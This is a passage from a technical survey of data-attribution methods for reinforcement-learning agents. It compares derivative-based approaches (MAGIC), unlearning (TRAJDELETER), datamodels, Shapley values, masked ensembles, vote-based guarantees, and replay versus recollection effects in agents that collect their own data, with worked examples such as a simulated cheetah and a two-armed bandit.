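For removals of a random 1% of an image classifier's training images, *MAGIC* had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it scored 0.97 on the same test with instruction-tuning data, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

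The derivative is exact, but the predicted effect of a removal is an approximation. *MAGIC* extends a straight line from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal, and adds the predicted effects for a set. For the two trajectories with a tilt of 2, it would predict a torque of 0.72, just like the influence function. The high LDS shows that this works for random sets of 1%, but not that it works for a set of near-duplicates.

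In principle, the method suits an actor-critic agent well. Throughout training, it can track the actor, the critic and any slowly updated copy of the critic used for the targets. The chain rule then accounts for the coupling between the losses, and training doesn't have to converge. The developer would still need a differentiable output, such as a torque or the gap between two action values, because a choice from a list of actions changes in jumps.

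The main obstacle is that training may not be *smooth*. In smooth training, doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines aren't smooth, though modified versions often are. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which supplies the algorithm behind *MAGIC*, also modifies training so that the derivatives predict the effects of changes, and uses them on models with up to two billion parameters. In an offline agent, a small change to the critic alters the targets, which alter the critic again, over perhaps a million updates. If such changes grow, the derivative will be exact but useless for predicting a removal. A developer might have to change the training procedure, and the result would then explain the modified agent rather than the original.

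Compute is less of a problem. Chen and colleagues estimate that computing one such derivative takes about as much compute as a training run, and it covers every trajectory at once. But each output needs its own pass back through training. For HalfCheetah, differentiation therefore takes less compute than the 1,000 leave-one-out retrainings for up to roughly a thousand outputs, or about 170 states if someone wants all six torques in each.

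Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by combining outputs. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, one pass can return the influences on a weighted sum of many outputs. Their method chooses a few informative sums and uses them to estimate the influences on each separate output. They tested it on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights, where it did better than existing alternatives with the same number of passes. It could greatly reduce the number of passes for a cheetah in similar states, if the same trajectories influence its torques in all of them.

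*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied *MAGIC* to robots that learn by imitation. A model that processes images and text proposes tasks on which an operator could collect data. The method scores each recorded trajectory by how much it lowers the policy's error on a few trajectories from the target task, then selects the task with the highest average score for more data collection. It recomputes the scores after each batch, because a useful task becomes less useful once the data cover it well.

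To save compute, they differentiated through a shorter training run than the final policy's. This run lasted at most 500 steps in simulation, or 300 for the real robot, and they differentiated through only the last part of it, at least 50 steps. The final policies they tested trained for 10,000 or 25,000 steps. Each round of scoring took 10 to 15 minutes on four A5000 GPUs.

As a check, they compared the average score of each dataset with the success rate of a policy trained on it. The rank correlations on three simulated tasks were 0.75, 0.78 and −0.23. They note that success rates varied little on the third task, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The comparison used datasets collected by different methods, so it is not an LDS. It suggests that the scores often help in choosing what to collect, but it doesn't test whether removing a particular trajectory would change a particular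 action.

### Making a trained agent forget

One could also edit the existing agent until it resembles one that never saw the trajectories, instead of predicting the retrained agent. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for offline agents. It is meant for cases involving privacy, copyright or tampering, where someone may need to delete data without retraining from scratch.

The editing has two stages. In the first, which lasts 8,000 updates, the policy learns to choose actions with low estimated value in the states of the forgotten trajectories and actions with high estimated value in all other recorded states. It maximises

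$$\mathbb{E}_{s \in \text{remaining}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \in \text{forgotten}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the main tests. The critic continues to learn during this stage. The second stage, of 2,000 updates, uses only the remaining trajectories. It pulls the critic's estimates back towards those of the original critic and continues to improve the policy, which keeps the agent from becoming unstable.

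Gong and colleagues tested this with six offline algorithms on HalfCheetah and two other simulated robots. They used the medium-expert data from D4RL and removed 1% or 5% of the trajectories. For HalfCheetah, the editing took 3.2 minutes on average, compared with 223.4 minutes for retraining. That advantage depends on slow training code, since the fast code described earlier retrains one such agent in 3.1 minutes, though the editing could presumably be made faster too.

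They checked the edited agents in two main ways. The first was a test called *TrajAuditor*, which trains five copies of the original agent a little further on the full data, then compares their critics' estimates along a targeted trajectory with those of the edited agent. If the edited agent's estimates differ enough from the copies', the trajectory counts as forgotten. By this test, the editing removed 94.8% of the targeted trajectories on average. The second check was the edited agents' average return, which differed from that of retrained agents by 0.9% to 2.2%, depending on the robot.

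Neither check compares the edited agent's actions with a retrained agent's, state by state. *TrajAuditor* tests for a difference from the original agent, so an agent that had only become worse in the relevant states could pass. Two simulated cheetahs can also earn the same return with different torques. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the edited agent would act as a retrained one would in a given state, which is what attribution requires.

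Both stages of the procedure may preserve the influence of the trajectories that the agent should forget. In the first, the critic still trains on the full dataset, including those trajectories. In the second, it learns to match the original critic, which also trained on them. In the three-trajectory example, the original critic values kicking at A at 9 only because trajectory 3 shows the cheetah getting up from B. If a developer asked the agent to forget trajectory 3, the second stage would pull the value of kicking back towards 9, since the recording of that kick remains in the data. The edited agent would probably still kick, whereas an agent retrained without trajectory 3 would wriggle.

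The first stage can also make the agent forget too much. If many other trajectories include running from the same states, an agent retrained without the forgotten ones would still run just as well. But the editing still pushes the policy towards poor actions in those states, and only the remaining data counteract this. An attribution method based on this editing could therefore identify a redundant trajectory as essential.

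Gong and colleagues do not propose using their method for attribution, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried this since. A direct test would be to make a HalfCheetah agent forget one cluster, retrain an agent without that cluster, and compare the two agents' torques in a few hundred states, repeating this for each of the ten clusters.

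## Learning removal effects from many partial trainings

Removing one trajectory at a time uses many training runs inefficiently, because each run tests only one of the 1,000 trajectories. Leaving out a random half of the data tests all of them in every run. This approach also needs no derivatives, so it works for an actor and a critic that train each other.

### Predicting the output from the data

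*Datamodels* (2022) presents the simplest version of this idea, for image classifiers. With an agent, the developer would draw a random subset of the trajectories, train a policy on it from scratch, and record a number of interest, such as one torque in a chosen state. After $m$ such runs, a linear regression finds a constant $\tau_0$ and one weight $\tau_i$ per trajectory that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(f_j - \tau_0 - \sum_{i \in D_j}\tau_i\Big)^2,$$

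where $D_j$ is the $j$-th subset and $f_j$ is the number recorded for it. The fitted model is a *datamodel*. It predicts the output for any other subset by adding up the weights of the trajectories in it.

The earlier agent, with three recordings of "right" (returns of 10, 10 and 1) and two of "left" (5 and 5), illustrates what the weights mean. The output is the mean return for "right" minus the mean return for "left". To keep the example small, every subset includes both 5s, and the mean for "right" is set to 0 if it has no recordings. A regression on all eight possible subsets gives a constant of −1.5, a weight of 4 for each 10, and a weight of −2.75 for the 1.

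| Recordings of "right" | True margin | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 1 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 10 and 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −4 | −4.25 |
| none | −5 | −1.5 |

The datamodel gives each 10 a weight of 4, above its leave-one-out effect of 1.5, because half of the subsets lack the other 10. It therefore predicts −4.25 for removing both, close to the true value of −4, while adding up the two leave-one-out effects gives −1. But the datamodel also wrongly predicts that removing just one 10 would make the agent go left, an error that only retraining would reveal.

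Linear fits work much better for large neural networks than for this tiny average. In *Datamodels*, researchers trained 100 networks on each of several new subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and averaged their outputs. The linear fits' predictions matched these averages almost perfectly.

Training on random halves of the data estimates removal effects much more precisely than removing one trajectory at a time. With 10,000 HalfCheetah trainings, a developer could leave out each of the 1,000 trajectories in ten runs and estimate its effect with a standard error of about 0.32$\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The same number of trainings on random halves gives about 0.02$\sigma$, assuming that the effects add up and the noise is no worse. Removing trajectories one at a time would take over 200 times as many runs to reach that precision.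 However, the datamodel measures effects on agents trained on half the data, and these may differ from the effects on the agent being explained.

The size of the subsets also determines which effects show up. Suppose ten recordings show the cheetah getting up, and any one of them is enough to teach the agent that movement. A given recording then matters only in runs that lack the other nine. That happens in about 0.2% of runs if each subset holds half the data, but in 39% if each holds a tenth. Small subsets are better at exposing the effects of redundant recordings, but they produce policies less like the original.

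### Choosing recordings for robots

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) applied datamodels to robots that learn by imitation, to pick out the recordings in a large, mixed collection that would help with a particular task. One test used MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The collection combined 4,000 expert episodes with a million steps from an SAC agent that succeeded 21% of the time.

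They trained 10,000 small policies, each on a random tenth of the collection, in eight hours on eight A100 GPUs, or about 23 seconds of GPU time per policy. As the output, they used each policy's error on five expert demonstrations of the target task, which avoided running every policy in the simulator. Only the demonstrations changed between tasks, so the same 10,000 policies served all 50. Policies for HalfCheetah would be equally reusable, since each gives torques in any state. At 72,000 weights each, 10,000 of them would fit in about three gigabytes.

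In MetaWorld, policies trained on the highest-scoring tenth of the data did about 10% better than those trained on data chosen by the best competing method, which selected recordings similar to the demonstrations. On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried using the simulator success rate as the output instead of the error on demonstrations, but the resulting selections were only slightly better.

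Training larger policies 10,000 times would have taken too long, so Dass and colleagues differentiated through the last 100 training steps, much as *GUILD* did later. This takes three to five times as long as ordinary training. On ten simulated household tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 37.8% of the time on average, compared with 36.4% for the best similarity method. This is hardly a difference, and they came first on only two of the ten tasks. On real robots the gap was much wider, 61% against 40%, although each figure comes from single training runs and 14 to 39 attempts per experiment.

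Like those of *CUPID*, these results don't test whether a weight correctly predicts how one action changes after a removal. They do bear on explanation in one way, because the recordings with the highest and lowest scores usually looked alike and often came from the same kind of robot or the same dataset. Dass and colleagues suggest that similar scenes can come with different actions, some of which help the policy and some of which harm it. A method based on resemblance would have trouble telling the helpful recordings from the harmful ones.

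They also found that the best unit to score depends on the amount of data. With a very large collection, a policy trains on each recording only a few times, which makes the effects of short segments too noisy to estimate, so they scored whole trajectories. On a collection of 4,500 demonstrations, 15-step segments worked better than 30-step segments or whole trajectories.

### Averaging over every order

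The *Shapley value*, which comes from a 1953 paper on game theory, divides a group's result among its members. Imagine adding the trajectories to an empty dataset one by one, in random order, and retraining after each addition. A trajectory's value is the average change at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big].$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of trajectories that come before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output of an agent trained on $S$. In the example, each 10 has a value of about 4.6 and the 1 about −2.2. Unlike the leave-one-out effects, these values add up to exactly 7, the total change from no recordings of "right" to all three.

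This makes the values a fair way to share credit, but they predict the effect of removing a trajectory poorly. Subtracting the value of one 10 from the original margin gives −2.6, while the true margin after removing it is 0.5. The average gives a lot of weight to what a trajectory adds when there is little other data, but a developer with 1,000 trajectories wants to know what it adds when there is plenty.

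An exact calculation requires training an agent on every subset of the trajectories. Sampling random orders requires fewer trainings, but a single order of 1,000 trajectories still takes 1,000. With 10,000 trainings, we can therefore sample ten orders, which gives ten differences per trajectory, each between two noisy runs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, limited the computation by using a very small problem. An agent pushes an object along a line and tries to hold it near a target without using much force. It learns with REINFORCE, an algorithm without a critic that makes actions more likely when better rewards follow them. The dataset had 50 trajectories, each run made 50 updates, and they took 2,500 random samples. Even so, they replaced 80% of the evaluations with a shortcut that makes only one update.

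Informative trajectories, in which the position, speed and push vary in many combinations, tended to be less valuable, with a correlation of −0.38 between information and value. The researchers had expected them to be the most valuable. When they rescaled the states so that all directions varied equally, the correlation rose to +0.29. They attribute the negative correlation to uninformative trajectories giving noisier updates, which help plain REINFORCE escape from poor policies. Rescaling evens out the noise, so information matters more. The theory behind this assumes that a good and a poor region of policies lie next to each other, and the correlations are modest. But the change of sign shows that a trajectory can be valuable to one learning algorithm and not to another. An explanation of the actions of a cheetah trained with SAC may therefore be wrong for a cheetah trained on the same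 recordings with a different method.

The values did badly as a guide to which data to delete:

| Training data | Final return |
|---|---|
| all 50 trajectories | −16,412 |
| without a random 20% | about −37,000 |
| without the lowest 20% by leave-one-out effect | −49,236 |
| without the lowest 20% by Shapley value | −222,496 |
| a random 30% | −58,840 |
| the top 30% by Shapley value | −78,169 |
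| the bottom 30% by Shapley value | −200,000 |

Li and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out effects suit deletion better and that Shapley values are good at identifying harmful trajectories. Yet random deletion beat both methods, and training on a random 30% of trajectories beat training on the 30% with the highest values. Training on only the lowest-valued trajectories did produce a very poor agent. But if those trajectories were harmful, deleting them should have helped, and instead it made the agent far worse. They may have been useless alone but essential in combination with the others, which a single score per trajectory can't represent.

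### A network with parts that never saw the data

Hiraoka and colleagues need only one training run. They build the policy and the critic from 20 small networks each, combining the outputs of each set. Every block of 5,000 consecutive steps gets a random *mask*, which switches each small network on or off with equal probability. Training on a step from that block uses and updates only the networks that are switched on. To estimate what the agent would do without the block, the method flips the mask and uses the networks that never trained on it, on average ten of each 20.

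An estimate therefore takes one pass through part of the network, so the method needs about a day, while leave-one-out would need 462 days. The 462-day figure already assumes removing data in blocks of 5,000 steps, which the researchers chose because the effect of a single step was too small to see. For HalfCheetah, a block would be five full trajectories.

The main test of accuracy measures whether networks that trained on a block fit that block better than networks that didn't. On four simulated robots, this was true of the critic for over 90% of the stored experiences, and of the policy for over 70% to over 90%, depending on the robot. Chance would give 50%. The results show that the masks keep some of the training separate, but the test is weak because it doesn't compare any estimate with an agent retrained without the block.

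In another test, Hiraoka and colleagues inserted 5,000 steps whose rewards they had reversed and multiplied by 100. The method marked these steps as highly influential on the critic in seven of eight environments. But it measures influence as a difference in squared errors, which is likely to be large for such rewards whether or not the steps affect anything else. A simple check for extreme rewards could also have found these steps.

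The more basic problem is that information about a block can still reach networks that never trained on it. In the three-trajectory example, the cheetah kicks because trajectory 3 shows that it can get up from its belly. Suppose the trajectories have separate masks. The critic's target for the kick in trajectory 1 comes from the networks in trajectory 1's mask, and about half of those also trained on trajectory 3. Through the target, they pass trajectory 3's high value to the networks in the mask that did not train on it. Flipping the mask of trajectory 3 may then leave an agent that still kicks, although a retrained one would wriggle. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that no such leak occurs if the networks in a mask learn almost entirely from that mask's data, but this assumption rules out the way a critic combines trajectories.

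The method may still be useful for repairing agents that trained badly. In the two worst of ten training runs on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the researchers found the block whose flipped mask raised the return most. Using that mask improved the average return from about 1,000 to over 3,000. In some of the harmful blocks, the robot stumbled or fell. Part of the improvement may come from trying many combinations of small networks and keeping the best. Flipping masks that belong to no data would measure this effect, and would also provide a version of the same-data control that takes little compute.

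The method explains an agent designed for that purpose, like the controller that Sun and colleagues built from stored examples. Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge that the masks change how the agent learns, so the estimates may not apply to an ordinary SAC agent trained on the same data.

### A guaranteed minimum from votes

In COPA's voting agent, described earlier, each policy trains on its own share of the trajectories, so an action that wins by 34 votes to 16 still wins by at least 26 to 24 after any eight removals. In general, if the winner $a$ has $n_a$ votes, the action is safe against the removal of

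$$K = \min_{b \neq a}\left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - t_b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

trajectories, where $t_b$ is 1 if action $b$ would win a tie against $a$ and 0 otherwise. The smallest leave-out set therefore has at least $K + 1$ members. This holds for every combination of trajectories, including those that matter only jointly, and the developer only has to count votes.

Wu and colleagues use each trajectory's contents to decide which policy's share it goes into. For Atari games, they add up all the trajectory's pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of policies. If they assigned trajectories to the policies in turn, removing the first would move all the others to a different policy.

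They tested this on two Atari games and a motorway simulator. The table gives the average $K$ over the steps of an episode, with ranges for three learning algorithms. The scores are for one of them, DQN.

| Environment | Average $K$, 30 policies | Average $K$, 50 policies | Score of 50 voters | Score of one policy trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.6–9.9 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
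| Breakout | 1.1–1.4 | 2.1–2.4 | 60 | 98 |
| Highway | 4.2–5.0 | 6.5–8.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 |

Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, allows the strongest guarantees because moving forward is usually right and the policies agree. Wu and colleagues raised $K$ slightly in Freeway by adding up the votes from the last four states. The same change cut the score from 60 to 15 in Breakout, where the paddle often has to change direction.

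The guarantees are small compared with the datasets. Breakout has 209,049 trajectories, about 4,200 per policy, but the typical guarantee is only that removing any two of them won't change the agent's action. The smallest set whose removal would change the action is probably much larger, because losing one trajectory in 4,200 would rarely change a policy's vote. Wu and colleagues prove that vote counts alone can't give a better bound, since with some learning algorithm, losing a single trajectory could change a policy's vote.

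Retraining the voting policies can show how close the bound is to the true minimum. Suppose 1,000 trajectories are split among 50 policies, 20 to each, and the vote is 34 to 16, with ties going to the second action. Removing each trajectory in turn and retraining only the policy that used it takes 1,000 runs. If nine of the 34 policies each switch to the second action after losing one trajectory, removing those nine trajectories together ties the vote at 25 and changes the action. No smaller set would work, because removing eight trajectories could switch at most eight policies, leaving the vote at 26 to 24. If retraining is repeatable, the nine trajectories would be an exact smallest leave-out set for a neural network agent. Finding them takes no search through combinations because the policies share no data.

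Like the guarantee, this set would explain only the voting agent. Voting requires a finite list of actions, but taking the median instead would extend the method to torques. If 51 policies are ordered by their torque at the back thigh, the median is the 26th. After any eight removals, the median torque must still lie between the original 18th and 34th torques.

Practical guarantees of this kind are still rare. According to Liu and colleagues, most other work on arbitrary tampering with training data is theory about simplified problems.

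### Groups that matter only together

The methods differ most in how they treat trajectories that have little effect alone and a large effect in combination.

| Method | Trainings in the tests | Unit | Groups that matter only jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodel | 10,000, each on a tenth of the data | trajectory or segment | raise the weights of their members, if the subsets are small enough |
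| Shapley value | 2,500 samples for 50 trajectories, mostly with one update | trajectory | share their effect among their members |
| Masks | 1 | block of 5,000 steps | visible only within a block |
| Votes | 30 to 100, each on a separate share | trajectory | ruled out below a certain size, but not identified |

Masks could in principle be used to test several blocks together, by using only the small networks that trained on none of them. But each added block rules out about half of the remaining networks, so of the original 20, about five are left after two blocks and one after four.

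The runs used to fit a datamodel are more promising because they contain more information than its weights. If each of 10,000 runs uses a random half of the HalfCheetah data, about 2,500 of them lack both members of any given pair, and 5,000 lack exactly one. A developer can compare these runs to see whether losing both trajectories has a larger effect than the two single effects added together. With 499,500 pairs to check, the extra effect would have to exceed about a fifth of the standard deviation between runs to be distinguishable from chance. At the fast speed, the original runs take 517 GPU-hours and the comparison needs no more training, whereas retraining ten times without each pair would take 258,000 GPU-hours.

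Testing larger groups requires training on smaller subsets, so that enough subsets lack the whole group. Only one in 1,024 random subsets containing half the trajectories lacks all ten members of a given group, compared with 35% of those containing a tenth. There are also far too many possible groups to check, so the developer would have to propose candidates, for instance from clusters or from the trajectories with the highest weights. The developer then needs to test each candidate by retraining the agent on the full dataset without that group, because a pair that decides the action of an agent trained on 500 trajectories may be redundant for one trained on 1,000.

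## Agents that collect their own data

An online agent has no fixed dataset from which to leave something out. Suppose a simulated cheetah learning online lands on its back in its third episode, kicks by chance, rolls over and runs. It learns to kick when it is on its back, so many of its later episodes show it getting up. If it had learned nothing from episode 3, those later episodes might have been different too, so removing only episode 3 from its data may not show what it would do now.

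If it trains on the same later episodes, it still sees plenty of successful kicks and probably ends up kicking. If it gathers its own, it may fail in all of them and never learn that kicking helps, or it may happen to kick in episode 9 and end up much the same.

*Replay* reruns the learning updates on the recorded data without the chosen item. *Recollection* also leaves the item out, but lets the changed agent collect new data from that point on. Replay produced the exact answers for the driving agent, and the masks of Hiraoka and colleagues approximate replay.

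Recollection also complicates the smallest leave-out set. A developer using replay can remove episodes 3 and 500 together. With recollection, though, an agent that skips episode 3 gathers different data afterward, so the original episode 500 never happens and can't be removed.

### Defining the two effects

In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege defines both effects for an agent that trains for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the agent has parameters $\theta_t$ and gathers data $z_t$, which could be one action and its reward or a whole batch of episodes. Then it updates its parameters:

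$$z_t \sim K_t^{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid z_{1:t-1}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U_t(\theta_t, z_t, w_t).$$

The distribution $K$ of the next data depends on both the agent and everything that has happened so far. The weight $w_t$ is normally 1. Setting it to 0 lets the agent have the experience without learning from it, so only what happens afterward can change.

Let $F$ be the number to explain, such as the trained agent's probability of kicking, and let a prime mark the agent with $w_t = 0$. The two effects are

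$$\text{replay} = F\big(\theta'_{T+1}(z_{1:T})\big) - F\big(\theta_{T+1}(z_{1:T})\big),$$

$$\text{recollection} = \mathbb{E}'\big[F(\theta'_{T+1}) \mid z_{1:t}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta_{T+1}) \mid z_{1:t}\big].$$

Replay runs both agents through the same complete log. Recollection uses the log only up to round $t$, then averages over the data each agent would collect itself.

The trained agent appears in the second formula only as one possible outcome of the original process. Even with nothing left out, an agent that restarts from round $t$ will gather different data, because its actions are partly random. The recollection effect therefore describes what such an agent tends to become. The same-data control must also become a set of reruns from round $t$ with the item kept in.

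Replay is the right choice for a developer who has kept the log and wants to know what to delete before retraining on it. Recollection is necessary for someone who wants to know how the agent came to behave as it does, or who plans to run the whole process again.

### A bandit in which the two disagree

Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs, using a *two-armed bandit*, a problem with two actions, arm 0 and arm 1, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability. The agent picks arm 1 with probability $p$. When arm 1 gives a reward, the agent raises the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ by $\eta/p$. When arm 0 gives a reward, it lowers them by $\eta/(1-p)$. A pull without a reward leaves the policy unchanged. Because each update is divided by the probability of picking that arm, the agent reacts more strongly to a reward from an arm it seldom picks.

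The agent starts at $p = 1/4$. In round 1 it picks arm 1 and gets a reward, and a step size of $(\log 3)/4$ moves it to $p = 1/2$. The proof allows a range of values for the second and last round. In this example, the step size is 2, arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 gives one 99% of the time.

| Round 2 | Chance at $p = 1/2$ | Chance at $p = 1/4$ | Final $p$ with both updates | Final $p$ without the first |
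|---|---|---|---|---|
| arm 1 pays | 50% | 25% | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| arm 0 pays | 49.5% | 74.25% | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| arm 0 pays nothing | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With both updates, the final $p$ averages 0.502. Replay without the first update gives 0.512, averaged over the original agent's possible second rounds, so the early reward for arm 1 seems to have made the agent slightly less likely to pick arm 1. Under recollection, the agent still has $p = 1/4$ when it chooses its second action, and the final $p$ averages 0.268, so by this measure the early reward made the agent much more likely to pick arm 1.

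Replay gives the odd answer because it trains the agent on a second round that the agent would often not have had. An agent at $p = 1/4$ gets a bigger push towards arm 1 when that arm pays and a smaller push away when arm 0 pays, so its $p$ ends up slightly higher after either reward. But if the agent had chosen for itself, it would usually have picked arm 0.

Rege explains the reversal differently, saying that an agent gets no reward from a poor arm and therefore moves to the better one. That can't happen under the paper's own update rule, because a missing reward changes nothing. The proof doesn't depend on this explanation.

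This result depends on very large steps. In the example, one reward takes the policy from 0.5 to 0.98, and the proof needs a second step size above 1. Rege also shows that, when steps are small and the policy stays away from 0 and 1, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the step size. The replay effect shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so replay becomes a good approximation. However, if the step size is constant, the bound on the gap also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so it gives little assurance about an agent that takes small steps for thousands of rounds.

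### What replay can't recover

For a small change in the weight of round $t$, Rege splits the recollection effect into two parts:

$$\text{recollection} = \mathbb{E}[\text{replay}] + \sum_{c} \dot Q(c)\, F\big(\theta_{T+1}(c)\big).$$

The sum runs over every possible sequence $c$ of later data, and $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of that sequence changes. For the cheetah, reducing the weight of episode 3 makes sequences with a lot of floundering more likely, and after training on these the cheetah is less likely to kick.

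Replay can't supply the second part. Rege proves that, in general, it isn't enough even for a developer who knows how likely every possible future was for the original agent and can replay each one with the item left out. Those replays don't show how a changed agent would have changed the probabilities.

The proof compares environments in which the second round is a coin toss whose result is the final outcome. For the original agent, the coin is fair in every environment. If the agent skips its first update, the chance of heads might drop to 12% in one environment and rise to 88% in another. In both, replay estimates that the first update had no effect.

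The effect of leaving data out can be recovered from the original agent's runs if the agent affects its future data only through its actions. The developer reweights each run by how much more or less likely the policy trained without that data would have been to choose the same actions. This requires knowing the learning rule and the policy's action probabilities, and the original agent must have had some chance of producing every run that the changed agent could produce. Recovery fails if the agent's internal state also influences the data in some unknown way, for example if a human trainer sets easier tasks whenever the agent displays low confidence.

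A simulated cheetah meets the main condition, since the simulator responds only to torques, but the weights would be hard to use. If the changed policy makes every recorded action 1% less likely, a single episode of 1,000 steps gets a weight of about 1 in 23,000, so the estimate would depend on a few runs with unusually large weights. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the whole distribution of runs, while an ordinary training log records only one. With a simulator, collecting the data again is easier than reweighting it. Reweighting would be most valuable where nobody can repeat the process, for example with patients, but those cases also have the fewest runs.

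### Scoring the records of one round

Hu and colleagues, whose deletion of harmful records was mentioned at the start, avoid most of these difficulties by explaining one round of training at a time, since the data are fixed within a round. They use *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used online algorithm. In each round of their tests on standard control problems, the agent runs its current policy for 2,048 steps, then makes ten passes over the resulting records to update the policy before collecting new data.

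Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and an *advantage estimate*, which approximates how much better the action was than the agent's average action in that state. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one round.

The method scores each record against one of two targets:

$$f^{\text{action}} = \log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat A(s,a)\big].$$

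The action target is the log-probability of one chosen action in one chosen state. The return target is an average over the round's own records. It rises when the policy favours actions that seemed better than average, as measured by the advantage estimate $\hat A$. The score is TracIn's sum of gradient products, restricted to that round's updates.

On FrozenLake, a small grid with a goal and some holes, the records that most harmed the return target had inaccurate advantage estimates. Some were moves away from the goal with positive estimates, and others were good moves with negative estimates. Hu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages of the returns that followed, and found that many of the harmful records had estimates with the wrong sign and that the errors were large.

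This is expected, because a wrong sign makes PPO update the policy in the wrong direction. But inaccurate estimates may not be the whole explanation. On FrozenLake, deleting records by this mismatch alone worked about as well as using the influence scores, but on MiniGrid, a navigation task with many more states, it made training worse than no filtering. Hu and colleagues suggest that their averages were too noisy on MiniGrid, or that the influence scores capture other kinds of harm.

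They used the action target to follow how a behaviour forms. In a motorway simulator, they chose the action of slowing down close behind another car and looked at which records reinforced it most in each round. They describe three phases:

- At first, the top records show the same action with a positive advantage, or a different action with a negative one, in almost any state.
- Later, the top records come mainly from similar states, in which the car is also close behind another.
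- Near the end of training, most scores are close to zero and noise dominates them.

To measure this, they linked records from similar states and calculated how much the scores differed across the links. The differences were large in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. The same pattern appeared in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-link arm. The evidence covers only two behaviours, and the measure of similarity comes from the fully trained network, which may group states differently from the half-trained one. But if the pattern is general, a method that looks for records resembling the present situation would miss the experiences from which the agent first learned the action.

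### Filtering, and the limits of one round

Hu and colleagues tested the return scores by removing every record with a negative score from a single round and repeating that round's updates. The agent's return usually improved, while removing the same number of records at random usually made it worse. The scores could be misleading in rounds where ordinary PPO training was failing, because the return target relies on advantage estimates that may be wrong.

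Their full method, *iterative influence-based filtering* (IIF), filters the records in every round, so the improved policy collects the data for the next one. Across six environments, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance, and it usually reached a higher final return. Random filtering did much worse than both IIF and standard PPO. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Hu and colleagues tried several deletion rates and report the best. Deleting all the records with negative scores was often not the best choice, probably because the effect of removing many records together differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

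The results show that the return scores help identify which records to drop. They don't establish that removing a record with a high action score would make that action less likely. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation.

The restriction to one round seriously limits explanations of a finished agent. Training on FrozenLake took 50 rounds, so the scores for the last round cover 2% of the data. If the agent learned the behaviour in round 10, the records from round 50 will probably have scores near zero, and the scores from round 10 explain only the policy at the end of that round. Adding up the scores from all the rounds would ignore how later training strengthens or erases what the agent learned and how it changes the data.

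Rege shows how a short window can be a principled approximation. The later data respond to the removal for $L$ rounds, then their probabilities return to those of the original process, while learning continues to the end. With $L = 0$, this is replay averaged over the original agent's possible futures. With $L$ equal to the number of remaining rounds, it is full recollection. The error is the sum of the omitted rounds' contributions. The method of Hu and colleagues stops even earlier, leaving out the later learning as well as the later data.

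### Following a record through later rounds

A record's effect can change sign over a few rounds. *RL-IF*, by a group that overlaps with Hu and colleagues, describes two such records from LunarLander, a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Both seemed harmful at first, but they helped to stabilise the craft and were beneficial in the long run. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

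An earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, extended attribution over several rounds using replay. *RL-IF* moves to recollection. Its central quantity is

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f\big(\tilde\theta_T\big) - f\big(\theta_T\big),$$

where $\tilde\theta_T$ are the final parameters after the agent skips one use of record $z$ and gathers its later data with the changed policy. The unit is a single use in a single update, so a record that the agent goes over 20 times has 20 separate effects.

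*RL-IF* estimates this quantity without retraining. Skipping the record changes the parameters by $\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ the batch size. Each update in a later round then transforms the change:

$$\Delta \leftarrow A\Delta + B\Delta_0, \qquad A = I - \frac{\eta}{b}H, \qquad B = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log P(x)^\top.$$

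The *optimisation term* $A\Delta$ describes how the update strengthens or weakens the existing change, with $H$ as the summed Hessian of the batch. In the earlier policy with one weight, the same kind of factor shrank each change by a quarter per step. The *sampling term* $B\Delta_0$ accounts for how the change affects the data the agent collects. Here $\Delta_0$ is the change in the parameters at the start of that round's data collection, and $\nabla\log P(x)$ describes how such a change affects the probability of record $x$. If the changed agent would have produced $x$ more often, the push from $x$ gets more weight. Multiplying the final $\Delta$ by the gradient of $f$ gives the score, and a single backward pass through training gives the scores of all the records.

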